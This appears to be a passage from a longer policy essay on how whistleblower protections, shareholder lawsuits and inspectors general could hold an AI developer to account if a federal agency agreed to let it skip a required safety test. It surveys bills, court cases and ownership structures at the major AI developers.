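AI companies have had their own ways to keep employees quiet. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements or lose equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have barred employees who signed from criticizing the company indefinitely, even on the basis of public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk.

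OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms. It did so in response to press coverage, before any official had ordered it to. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about AI. Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC that the agreements broke SEC rules, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*.

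Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against real whistleblowers, but an employee may not know that or may not want to spend years finding out. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in a March 2026 report that sweeping agreements discourage people from reporting problems even when the agreements are unenforceable, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

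### Laws and bills for AI employees

California's SB 53 now protects whistleblowers at frontier developers if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager who can fix the problem. The report must concern either a breach of the act or a danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers may not use contracts to prevent these reports, and the largest must run an anonymous internal reporting channel.

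Two whistleblower lawyers objected in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that the act does not expressly let employees recover lost income or compensation for distress. But the act does let employees report to the state attorney general, so they can bypass a federal agency that has agreed to ignore the problem. Employees outside the safety team can use California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of any legal violation to a government agency or within the company.

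The European Union goes further. Its AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025, and since August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. The directive protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on the substance within three months (Ganz and Koch 2026, *AI Whistleblowing Law*). Whistleblowers may also go public if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the breach, for example because "an authority may be in collusion with the perpetrator". The directive would probably not stop a developer in San Francisco from firing an employee there.

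Senator Charles Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a federal equivalent, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who tell a regulator, the US attorney general, Congress or their own managers about breaches of federal law, serious dangers or weak security. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights. By June 2026 the bill had not left committee, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Neither version appears to have become law by early December, and the original bill will expire when the present Congress ends in January unless it passes first.

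The right to report to Congress is the bill's most useful feature when the executive has agreed not to enforce the rules, because members of Congress do not answer to the president. The executive would still have some control over retaliation complaints, which go first to the Labor Department. If the department fails to decide within 180 days, the employee can take the case to a federal jury. But a hostile department could reject the complaint quickly, leaving the employee with only an appeal. The department's record under Sarbanes-Oxley gives some reason for concern, since it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a public company (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2026).

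Under the bill, an employee who wins would get the job back and twice the lost pay. To win, the employee would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer could then avoid liability only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That standard matters because employers usually give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company denied any connection and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that the bill offers no reward for information.

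Two other proposals rely heavily on the executive. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from June 2026, combined whistleblower protections with a three-year restriction on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would create an under secretary of commerce to receive reports of AI incidents, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains. Anyone could submit a report, but the bill leaves out the draft's protections against retaliation and would displace SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Employees would then have a federal channel that ends with an official appointed by the commerce secretary, and they might lose their state channel.

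The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, copies the SEC's whistleblower rewards. People who tell the Commerce Department's export bureau about illegal AI chip exports would receive 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The bureau can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a shipment, so a report about $100 million of smuggled chips could lead to a $200 million penalty and a reward of $20 million to $60 million.

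That could attract employees of resellers and data centers in countries where the bureau has few staff. When Grunewald wrote, a single officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The bill suits cases where the government wants to catch smugglers but doesn't know who they are. But if the bureau has privately agreed to overlook a company's shipments, it will impose no penalty and the informant will get nothing. If it has licensed the shipments, there is no breach to report.

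### Dangers that break no law

Most state whistleblower laws protect only reports of lawbreaking, and an executive branch that consents to a company's conduct can sometimes make it legal. If the agency in the skipped test example grants a formal exemption, the developer can legally skip the test, and an employee who objects is reporting a danger, which these laws don't cover. A promise of non-enforcement can also weaken an employee's protection if it declares, as the TikTok letters did, that the company has committed no violation. The employee usually needs only a reasonable belief that the company broke the law, but the company would cite the letter as evidence that the belief was unreasonable.

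A developer can also run the test and ignore the result. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own evaluation shows that its new model could carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misrepresents the results and releases the model. When they wrote, before SB 53, it was unclear whether this would break any law, so an employee who told the government might have had no legal remedy if the company fired them.

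New York and Illinois already protect private employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public, and Grassley's bill would do so nationally for AI. But the bill would cover only a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues want to remove that phrase because a company could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one. The company might also point to the agency's approval.

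The case against broad protection is that it would endanger secrets. If every disclosure about a model were lawful, a company could hire a rival's engineer to obtain the rival's methods, and a public warning about a dangerous ability might help someone reproduce it. The Institute for Law & AI therefore favors protecting reports made through proper channels. That is sensible as long as at least one of those channels is outside the executive branch.

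Trade secret law needs a matching change. Since 2016, employees have had immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, but only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law could keep their job and still face a trade secret claim.

### People the laws leave out

Outside evaluators often know as much about a test as employees do. In the skipped test example, a research group that had agreed to test the model would know if the developer canceled. SB 53 does not cover the group's staff because they do not work for the developer, and Grassley's bill probably would not either. The developer could retaliate by denying the group access to its next model. Unpaid researchers who look for flaws in released models are in a similar position, because the developer can suspend their accounts. Gitau and colleagues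 propose protecting anyone who has access to a nonpublic system under a written agreement, which would cover the research group but not every unpaid researcher.

Some employees covered by these laws still have too much to lose by reporting. Equity makes up about half of an engineer's pay at some AI companies, and courts disagree about whether an employee can recover unvested shares. Many employees also depend on their employer for a visa. Someone on an H-1B, the most common visa for skilled workers, generally has at most 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, while a retaliation case can take years.

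### Where an employee could send the evidence

Suppose an employee of the developer has the internal message recording the decision to skip the test, along with a copy of the agency's letter. Each possible recipient could use these documents differently.

| Recipient | What it could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Consenting agency | Reverse its decision | It has promised not to act |
| State attorney general | Subpoena the developer and sue under state law | Usually cannot enforce the federal duty to test |
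| Congress | Hold hearings, demand documents and publish the letter | Cannot penalize the developer |
| Inspector general | Investigate why the agency agreed | Has authority over the agency, not the developer |
| Court | Order the developer to stop | Someone with a right to sue must bring a case |
| Press | Publish within days and alert everyone else | Sources inside the developer have little protection |

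The state attorney general is the best first choice if the developer falsely told customers that it tests every model. Otherwise, Congress is better. Any member can receive the evidence, but normally only a committee's majority can issue a subpoena, so the outcome depends heavily on which party controls the chamber.

An employee fired for reporting a skipped safety test can sue on their own. Losing the job is an obvious injury, so the employee has standing, and the case may bring the skipped test into the public record. But the court would compensate the employee rather than order the developer to run the test.

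The press cannot enforce anything, but it can work quickly. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter that his agency planned to save money on hotels by removing marshals from overnight flights during a hijacking alert. Members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan within a day. It later fired MacLean. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that whistleblower law protected his disclosure because it was forbidden only by an agency regulation, not by a statute.

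MacLean had this protection because he worked for the government. So an official in the consenting agency could give its letter to a reporter more safely than an employee of the developer could, if the letter was unclassified and no statute forbade its release. But the bodies that handle federal whistleblowers' complaints are part of the executive branch, and in 2025 President Trump fired the head of one and a member of another.

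An employee can report to more than one recipient. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. The SEC is not publicly known to have brought a case against the company as a result. But state attorneys general opened an investigation that November, after the newspaper's reports, and most states sued in 2023. The company, now called Meta, settled with nearly all of them in August 2026. The SEC enforces different laws from the states, so its inaction does not prove that it consented to anything. Still, if Haugen had sent the documents only to the SEC, the states might not have seen them.

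### Classified facts

Secrecy rules block most of these routes. People who give classified information to a reporter risk prison, and few state officials have the security clearance to receive it. In court, the executive can claim that evidence is a state secret, which sometimes ends the case. It can also revoke an employee's clearance, and judges are generally unwilling to review the reasons.

Inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees can still receive classified evidence, but the executive branch may keep evidence given to an inspector general from reaching the committees. Staff and contractors of the intelligence agencies can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence withheld a complaint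 about President Trump's phone call with Ukraine's president, because the Justice Department had advised that it did not qualify as an urgent concern. The inspector general told the committees that the complaint existed, and they received it about two weeks later.

A developer's own test records are normally unclassified, because the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Even if the details of a cyberattack test are secret, the fact that nobody ran it may not be, and an employee could report that fact without revealing the details. The risk of classification is greater when a developer tests its models jointly with an intelligence agency, since the agency might classify the whole arrangement. A testing law could prevent this by requiring the name and date of every mandatory test to remain public.

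## Shareholder suits

Anyone can buy a share in a listed company and ask whether it skipped a safety test, and a court can make the company answer. Shareholders risk very little by asking, whereas an employee who reveals a skipped test can lose a job and sometimes a visa. No president or agency has the power to dismiss a shareholder's suit. But shareholders sue over the value of their investment, so the law is useful to them mainly when a breach has cost the company or its investors money.

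They can bring three quite different actions:

| Action | Who may bring it | What they must show | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for company records | A current shareholder | A proper purpose, such as investigating misconduct, and some evidence of that misconduct | Nobody; the shareholder gets documents |
| Derivative suit | Someone who has owned shares since the misconduct | The directors breached their duties, and the board cannot fairly decide whether to sue | The company |
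| Securities fraud class action | People who traded shares while a false statement distorted the price | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, made knowingly or recklessly, and a resulting loss | Those investors |

Shareholders often demand records before filing a derivative suit, because judges dismiss complaints that lack specific facts. The state where a company is incorporated sets most of the rules for both the demand and the suit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all incorporated in Delaware.

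### Directors' duty to watch for lawbreaking

In the 1990s the health care company Caremark paid about $250 million to resolve accusations that it had paid doctors to refer patients. Its shareholders sued the directors for failing to stop the payments. In *In re Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge, William Allen, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Delaware's highest court later adopted this rule. Shareholders can win by proving that the directors never tried to set up such a system, or that they had one and consciously ignored its warnings. Carelessness is not enough. Allen called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

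Judges dismissed nearly all such claims until the Delaware Supreme Court's *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In 2015, a listeria outbreak traced to the plants of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker, killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workers. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for discussing the subject. The directors argued that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that the court found nominal compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety. The court let the case continue, and the parties settled for $60 million. Blue Bell was a private company, as Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*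 notes, so the duty also covers AI developers that have not listed their shares.

Boeing's shareholders used the same theory after two 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. They demanded records and got more than 600,000 pages. In 2021 a Delaware judge found that the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety. She called the first crash a red flag that the board "should have heeded but instead ignored", as quoted in ISS's *Investors Await Boeing 737 Max Settlement*. The suit went ahead even though the Federal Aviation Administration had certified the plane and let airlines keep flying it after the first crash.

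The directors settled two months later for $237.5 million, one of the largest sums ever in a derivative suit. Their insurers paid all of it, according to The D&O Diary's *Boeing Air Crash Derivative Lawsuit Settles for $237.5 Million* (2021). The money went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families, and came to about 1 percent of the roughly $20 billion the crashes had cost it. Boeing also promised changes, such as adding a director with safety experience. The settlement may have made later flights safer, but it came more than two years after the second crash.

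A developer's main product is its models, so a court would probably treat a legally required test for cyberattacks much as the court in the Blue Bell case treated food safety. A board that never asked whether the tests took place could face a *Caremark* claim. Its position would be different if it had read the agency's letter and then approved skipping the test, because it would have chosen to break the rule.

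### Whether the government's permission protects directors

In 1982 the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers may, and even should, break economic regulations when the profit exceeds the expected penalty. This view treats a penalty as only a business cost, and an agency that promises not to enforce a rule reduces that cost to zero.

Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly make a company break the law are disloyal to it, even if it profits. After an explosion killed 29 miners at a Massey Energy coal mine in 2010, the judge Leo Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". Most companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but Delaware does not let them do the same for knowing violations of law. A federal appeals court took a similar view of New York law in *Miller v. AT&T* (1974). AT&T had not collected a $1.5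 million telephone bill from the Democratic National Committee, and shareholders alleged that this was an illegal campaign contribution. The court held that directors could not defend an illegal contribution as a business decision.

Directors still have a duty not to knowingly break a rule that the executive branch has promised not to enforce. The executive branch's consent is therefore not a defense by itself, unless it is a valid exemption.

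The government's consent can still help directors show that they acted in good faith. In the TikTok letters, the government told each company that it had committed no violation, and a director who sincerely believed this did not knowingly break the law. Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen legal advisers. But the Supreme Court had just upheld the TikTok law, and Akamai's warning to investors suggests that at least one company did not think the assurances settled the question.

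A harder problem is that a derivative suit recovers what the company lost, and a developer that skips a test and pays no penalty may have lost nothing. If the government could still collect a penalty later, as it could from the companies that helped TikTok, a judge might postpone the shareholders' case until the government collected it. Shareholders could ask the court to order the company to stop the breach instead of asking for money, but they seldom do.

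### Getting the company's records

On June 10, 2025, an Alphabet shareholder trying to find out why the company had restored TikTok to its app store sued in Delaware for records about its compliance with the law (Perera, 2025, *Alphabet Investor Sues Company For TikTok Docs*). He said Alphabet had wrongly refused his request for the records and was still breaking the law by offering TikTok (Mealey's, 2025, *Stockholder Of Google Parent Sues Over Denial Of Demand To Inspect Records*). The attorney general's letters became public the next month, but not through Alphabet. No derivative suit against Alphabet's directors is publicly known to have followed.

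He had unusually good evidence, since anyone could see TikTok in the app store. Shareholders usually have to rely on what other people have discovered. An Amazon shareholder who asked for the company's antitrust records in October 2023 cited a suit by California and another by the FTC and 17 states, according to the law firm Duane Morris. If the federal government had agreed to leave Amazon alone, the shareholder would have had no FTC suit to cite. A state's suit can provide evidence when the federal government doesn't sue, so an OpenAI shareholder who wanted records about the Hugging Face attack could cite California's complaint.

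The Amazon case was also slow. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Books and Records Inquiry Limited in Scope by Chancery* (2025) reported that a judge ordered the company to hand over a limited set of board documents in November 2025, more than two years after the shareholder's request. A process that slow could not stop the release of an untested model.

Delaware's legislature has since limited the records shareholders can get through requests made after February 17, 2025, according to Morris James (2025), a Delaware law firm. Shareholders now normally receive only formal records, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board. To get emails, they usually have to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the emails are essential.

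The change does little to protect a board like Blue Bell's, because the lack of any mention of safety in its minutes is the evidence against it. It does more to protect managers who skip a test without telling the board, because the internal message recording their decision would probably stay inside the company unless an employee leaked it or a state attorney general subpoenaed it.

### When a false safety claim moves the share price

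Securities law protects people who trade shares rather than people whom a product endangers. Breaking a safety rule is not securities fraud, nor is merely keeping quiet about it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main antifraud rule over pure silence, though they can sue over a half-truth. Investors in the developer that skipped its test would therefore have to identify a false or misleading statement it had made.

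Suppose the developer states in its March annual report that it tests every model for cyberattack risks before release. In June it releases a model without the test, saving $100 million. When a newspaper reveals this in September, the share price falls from $100 to $88. Economists attribute $9 of the drop to the news and $3 to a wider fall in technology shares that day. Investors who bought after the June release still own 50 million of the developer's billion shares, so their losses from the false claim are 50 million × $9 = $450 million.

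A retiree who bought 100 of those shares in July could claim $900. Someone who bought 100 shares in January lost just as much from the news but has no claim, because the false statement came later. A hospital that fears an attack has no claim either, and the judge would not order the developer to run the test.

Companies usually settle such cases for a small fraction of the estimated losses. A settlement of 10 percent would be $45 million, less than the developer saved by skipping the test. The fall in the share price might deter managers more, because it cost shareholders $9 billion in total and managers often own a lot of shares.

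The agency's promise would weaken even this threat. The share price falls partly because investors expect penalties, so if the newspaper also reported that the agency had agreed to do nothing, the price might hardly move. The developer would have told the same lie, but the buyers would have little or no loss to recover.

SolarWinds, a software company, faced both kinds of suit after hackers used its software to reach government agencies and businesses in 2020. Its share price fell by more than a third within days. Shareholders brought a derivative suit against the directors, but a Delaware judge dismissed it in 2022, partly because the company had not broken any law on cybersecurity. Investors who had bought shares sued over a published statement describing strong security practices, which they said the company did not follow, and SolarWinds settled with them for $26 million. The SEC sued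 over the same statement in 2023 and dropped the case two years later, which did not affect the investors' settlement.

If Congress passed no binding safety rules for AI, a developer's directors could probably use the argument that worked for SolarWinds. But a precise public claim about testing would still expose the company to a fraud suit. This risk gives companies another reason to publish less, unless a law such as SB 53 requires disclosure.

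### Companies that restrict shareholder suits

The executive branch cannot dismiss a class action, but it can let companies avoid one. The SEC had long discouraged companies from forcing shareholders into arbitration, a private process that replaces a trial. In 2012 the investment firm Carlyle gave up such a plan after the agency's staff objected. On September 17, 2025, the SEC announced that a mandatory arbitration clause would no longer delay a company's plans to sell shares to the public.

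SpaceX, which owns xAI and listed its shares in June 2026, was the first major company to take advantage of this, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX Becomes the First Major IPO Issuer* (2026). Its bylaws bar class actions and in practice send the most important fraud claims to arbitration, as law professor Mohsen Manesh explained in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026). If more than three shareholders bring similar claims within three years, all but the first must wait.

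Without a class action, the retiree who lost $900 would have to bring a case alone, and no lawyer would take it for a share of $900. A pension fund that lost $9 million on a million shares could still afford to sue alone. SpaceX also gives up class settlements, which end the claims of everyone who does not opt out, whereas an arbitrator's award binds only the person who brought the claim. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* expected a court challenge and thought the company might face an impractical number of arbitrations.

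SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas Senate Bill 29, passed the next year, lets companies require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of the stock before they bring a derivative suit, and SpaceX chose the maximum. Manesh calculated that 3 percent was worth roughly $37 billion, more than a tenth of New York State's pension fund. Fortune (2026) reported that New York and California pension officials objected to the terms before the listing. Texas still lets shareholders sue directors over a knowing violation of law, which would cover a deliberately skipped test, but almost nobody owns enough SpaceX shares to sue.

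Companies have fair grounds to object to shareholder suits. Lawyers often file a class action soon after a share price drops, and the company's current shareholders bear the cost of a payout that goes to former and current shareholders after the lawyers take their fees. Still, a judge can tell weak cases from strong ones by reading the complaint, and a 3 percent threshold does not make that distinction.

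### What shareholders could do at each AI developer

Ownership differs so much among the leading developers that the same breach could bring a lawsuit at one and nothing at another.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Who controls it | Stake needed for a derivative suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026; Delaware | Founders hold 50.1% of most votes; a trust elects some directors | One share, or $2 million of shares to enforce its public benefit duty |
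| OpenAI | Private; Delaware | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | One share, or 2% (about $25 billion) to enforce its public benefit duty |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, listed since June 2026; Texas | Elon Musk | 3% (about $37 billion) |
| Google | Part of Alphabet, listed; Delaware | Two founders hold most of the votes | One share |

OpenAI's figure assumes the $1.25 trillion valuation it is seeking from investors. The company has postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). While it stays private, its investors can still sue over fraud, but they cannot rely on a market price to show that a false statement affected them all. Each investor would have to prove that they relied on the statement, which makes a class action difficult.

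A stricter rule applies to the document with which a company first sells shares to the public. If it contains a material false statement, people who bought those shares can recover their losses from the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the filing plays down both the danger from AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Even if that is right, the complaint is about emphasis, which is a poor basis for a suit.

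Anthropic and OpenAI are also public benefit corporations. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic says its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue if the directors get the balance wrong. Delaware requires those suing to own together at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing therefore reduced the necessary stake from billions of dollars to $2 million, which many investment funds could easily hold.

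Shareholders would still have trouble winning. Delaware judges accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and reached a conclusion a sensible person could reach. A board could probably satisfy that test by recording why it thought an early release would benefit humanity. The duty to balance is more useful to directors who want to spend money on safety, because it gives them an answer to shareholders who want higher profits. It adds little when a company breaks a binding rule, since directors of ordinary companies are also forbidden to do that.

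Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could act without going to court. Its five trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect three of the seven directors and nominate a fourth. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, reported that this nominee also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. If the trustees learned that the company had skipped a required test, they could replace the directors they elected, regardless of what the agency had promised. They might not be able to replace a majority, and they cannot overrule day-to-day decisions. Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

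Musk's suit against OpenAI tested a different way to enforce a company's mission. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, argued that it had betrayed its charitable purpose. He sought $150 billion, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The jury rejected his suit on May 18, 2026. He had sued as a former donor in 2024, a year before OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, so the verdict is weak evidence of what its shareholders could do now. Fortune (2026) reported that former board members testified at the trial about being misled by Altman, which would have made it harder for them to oversee the company.

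### Shareholders who profit from the breach

One objection to relying on shareholders to enforce safety rules is that they share in the profits from breaking them. If skipping a test saves the developer $100 million and the agency has promised not to act, the shareholders are $100 million richer, and a suit would only put that gain at risk. They may sue after a disaster, as Boeing's did, but by then it is too late for the test to prevent it.

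A large pension fund owns shares in banks, hospitals and power companies as well as in AI developers, so a cyberattack that damaged those businesses could cost it far more than it gained from an early release. The New York State Comptroller, who manages the state's pension fund, was a lead plaintiff in the Boeing case. The comptroller is elected, and the president cannot fire them. But most large investors prefer to stay out of court. The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst found in 2019 that the three biggest managers of index funds, which own shares in nearly every large company, had avoided leading securities class actions.

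An advocacy group could buy a few shares and sue for reasons unrelated to profit, but courts have resisted this. In 1969 Charles Pillsbury, who opposed the Vietnam War, bought shares in Honeywell because it made fragmentation bombs, and demanded its records. Minnesota's supreme court denied his demand in 1971 because he wanted to change the company's policy and had no real interest in his investment. Pillsbury was objecting to lawful business, so a group investigating a breach of law would have a stronger case, but it would have to explain how the breach threatened the company's value.

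A shareholder suit over a skipped safety test would be most convincing if the company might still have to pay for skipping it, because shareholders would then have something to lose. That could happen if a later administration can withdraw the federal promise not to enforce the rule, if a state attorney general has a separate claim, or if customers relied on a false safety claim. Without any of these risks, shareholders would have little reason to sue and little chance of recovering money if they did.

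## Inspectors general and outside auditors

An inspector general can investigate an agency's decision to allow a breach. A shareholder can't sue over that decision, only over what the breach cost the company. Inspectors general work inside federal agencies, look for waste and misconduct, and report to both the agency's head and Congress. The role came out of the Watergate scandal, according to The Washington Times (2025), and about 70 agencies now have an inspector general.

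### What an inspector general can do

An inspector general can read nearly all of a federal agency's records, question its staff and publish the findings. The agency's head generally can't stop an investigation, although a few agency heads, such as the secretary of defense, can block one on national security grounds if they tell Congress. If an inspector general reports an especially serious problem, the agency's head must pass the report to Congress within seven days.

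In the skipped test example, an inspector could find the agency's letter, question the officials who wrote it and read their emails about it. Other outside enforcers can rarely prove why an agency did not enforce a rule. An inspector might learn that the developer had promised one of the officials a job, or that the official thought the test was pointless.

An inspector general cannot fine a developer, order it to run a test or recall a model. Inspectors make recommendations to their agency and refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department. They can subpoena a company's documents, but only to investigate the agency's programs. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to enforce most of an inspector's subpoena to a railroad, because the inspector was doing routine compliance checks that were the agency's job.

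A task force agreed the Accord's deadlines with the companies. Stan reported that the director of national intelligence chairs it and that the head of the White House science office attended. The director's office has an inspector general, but the science office does not, because the White House has none.

### Madoff and the 737 MAX

In August 2009 the SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, published a report of more than 400 pages on how the agency had missed Bernard Madoff's fraud. His staff questioned more than 100 people and searched millions of emails. The SEC had received six substantial complaints since 1992 and opened three examinations and two investigations, but its staff never properly checked whether Madoff was buying any shares. In 2006 Madoff gave them his account number at the clearinghouse that holds most American shares, and they did not check the account. He told Kotz he had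 expected to be caught then, because the account was nearly empty.

The report was valuable partly because it attributed the agency's failure to incompetence, when the public had good reason to suspect that someone there had protected Madoff. The SEC reorganized its enforcement division and later disciplined eight employees without firing any, but by then the investors' money was gone.

In October 2015, three years before the first 737 MAX crash, the Transportation Department's inspector general warned that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked an effective way to oversee manufacturers that certify parts of their own aircraft. The FAA agreed to improve its oversight.

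After the second crash, the transportation secretary asked for an audit of how the FAA had certified the plane. The inspector general's office published a timeline in June 2020 and its main findings in February 2021. Boeing had presented the flight-control software involved in both crashes as a small change to an existing system. It later made the software much more powerful without sending the FAA documents that explained the change. Some of the FAA's test pilots knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. The office also found that the Boeing employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf were not independent enough.

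The FAA accepted all 14 new recommendations but still had not adopted the approach to oversight that the inspector had asked for in 2015. An agency can agree with its inspector for years without following the inspector's recommendations, and an agency that has deliberately let a developer skip a test has even less reason to follow them.

### The bank rescue

In 2008 Congress authorized $700 billion to rescue banks and other companies from the financial crisis and created a special inspector general to oversee the program. The inspector could investigate the companies that took the money as well as the Treasury, which handed it out.

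The office soon proved useful. The Treasury had provisionally approved $553 million for Colonial Bank in Alabama. The inspector's agents helped uncover a fraud involving the bank and its largest mortgage customer, and the Treasury never paid. The customer's chairman, Lee Farkas, went to prison. Before the office closed in 2022, its investigations had helped recover more than $11 billion and secure prison sentences for about 300 people, including dozens of bankers. Other agencies worked on many of the same cases and share the credit.

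The special inspector could not prosecute anyone, but he could work with state attorneys general as well as the Justice Department. In 2010 he worked with New York's attorney general on the state's fraud suit against Bank of America under the Martin Act. An AI inspector with similar powers could give a state attorney general the developer's internal message about the skipped test, even if no federal official wanted to pursue the developer.

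Congress could create such an inspector for a federal AI testing program, but the executive might resist. In 2009 the Treasury questioned whether the inspector for the bank rescue was independent of the Treasury secretary, but dropped the matter after members of Congress objected. In 2020, when President Trump signed a law creating a similar inspector for pandemic loans, he declared that he would not let the inspector report to Congress without presidential supervision.

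### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after he returned to office, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including those at all but two cabinet agencies, according to the local news site AccessWDUN (2025). Each received the same two-sentence email, which gave "changing priorities" as the reason.

A president may dismiss an inspector general for almost any reason, but must tell Congress 30 days in advance and explain why. Congress made this rule stricter in 2022, after Trump removed two inspectors in 2020 with little explanation beyond saying he had lost confidence in them. In 2025 he dismissed inspectors without notice, and eight of them sued. The Justice Department replied that the president could remove them "at any time and with no preconditions", the broadcaster CJME reported.

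Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had almost certainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate the inspectors because he could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Bloomberg Government's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) quoted her conclusion that losing 30 days of work "is not irreparable harm". She postponed the rest of the case, including the inspectors' claim for back pay, until the Supreme Court ruled in a related dispute. The case was still open in July 2026.

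Her reasoning follows from the statute, but it leaves the notice rule very weak. A president who ignores the rule may have to pay a few weeks' salary. The public loses more, because an inspector about to publish an embarrassing report could use the 30 days' notice to finish it.

The president can also choose the replacements. During the 737 MAX audit in 2020, Trump made Howard Elliott acting inspector general of the Transportation Department while Elliott still headed one of the department's own agencies. The inspector general's office published its critical findings anyway. Inspectors have less capacity for such audits now. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the average cabinet inspector's office had shrunk by 19 percent since the end of 2024.

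### What *Trump v. Slaughter* means for an AI inspector

In a related case, *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three on June 29 that Congress cannot restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, and overruled a 1935 precedent. The majority held that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who uses it must answer to the president. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that, on this view, executive power includes making rules for private parties, deciding cases against them inside the agency and suing them on the government's behalf.

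The Court's holding did not discuss inspectors general, and it may not apply to them. They don't regulate or sue companies, and Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts conceding that "not all offices created by Congress necessarily come with executive power". The law on inspectors also requires the president only to give notice and reasons for removing one, and the reasons need not be good. However, inspectors do subpoena companies, and some of their agents can make arrests. Reyes had already questioned whether Congress may limit the president's power to remove them.

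If Congress let an AI inspector fine developers or take them to court, the president could almost certainly dismiss the inspector at will. Congress would have a better chance of protecting the inspector from dismissal if the inspector could only investigate and report, but someone else would then have to act on the reports.

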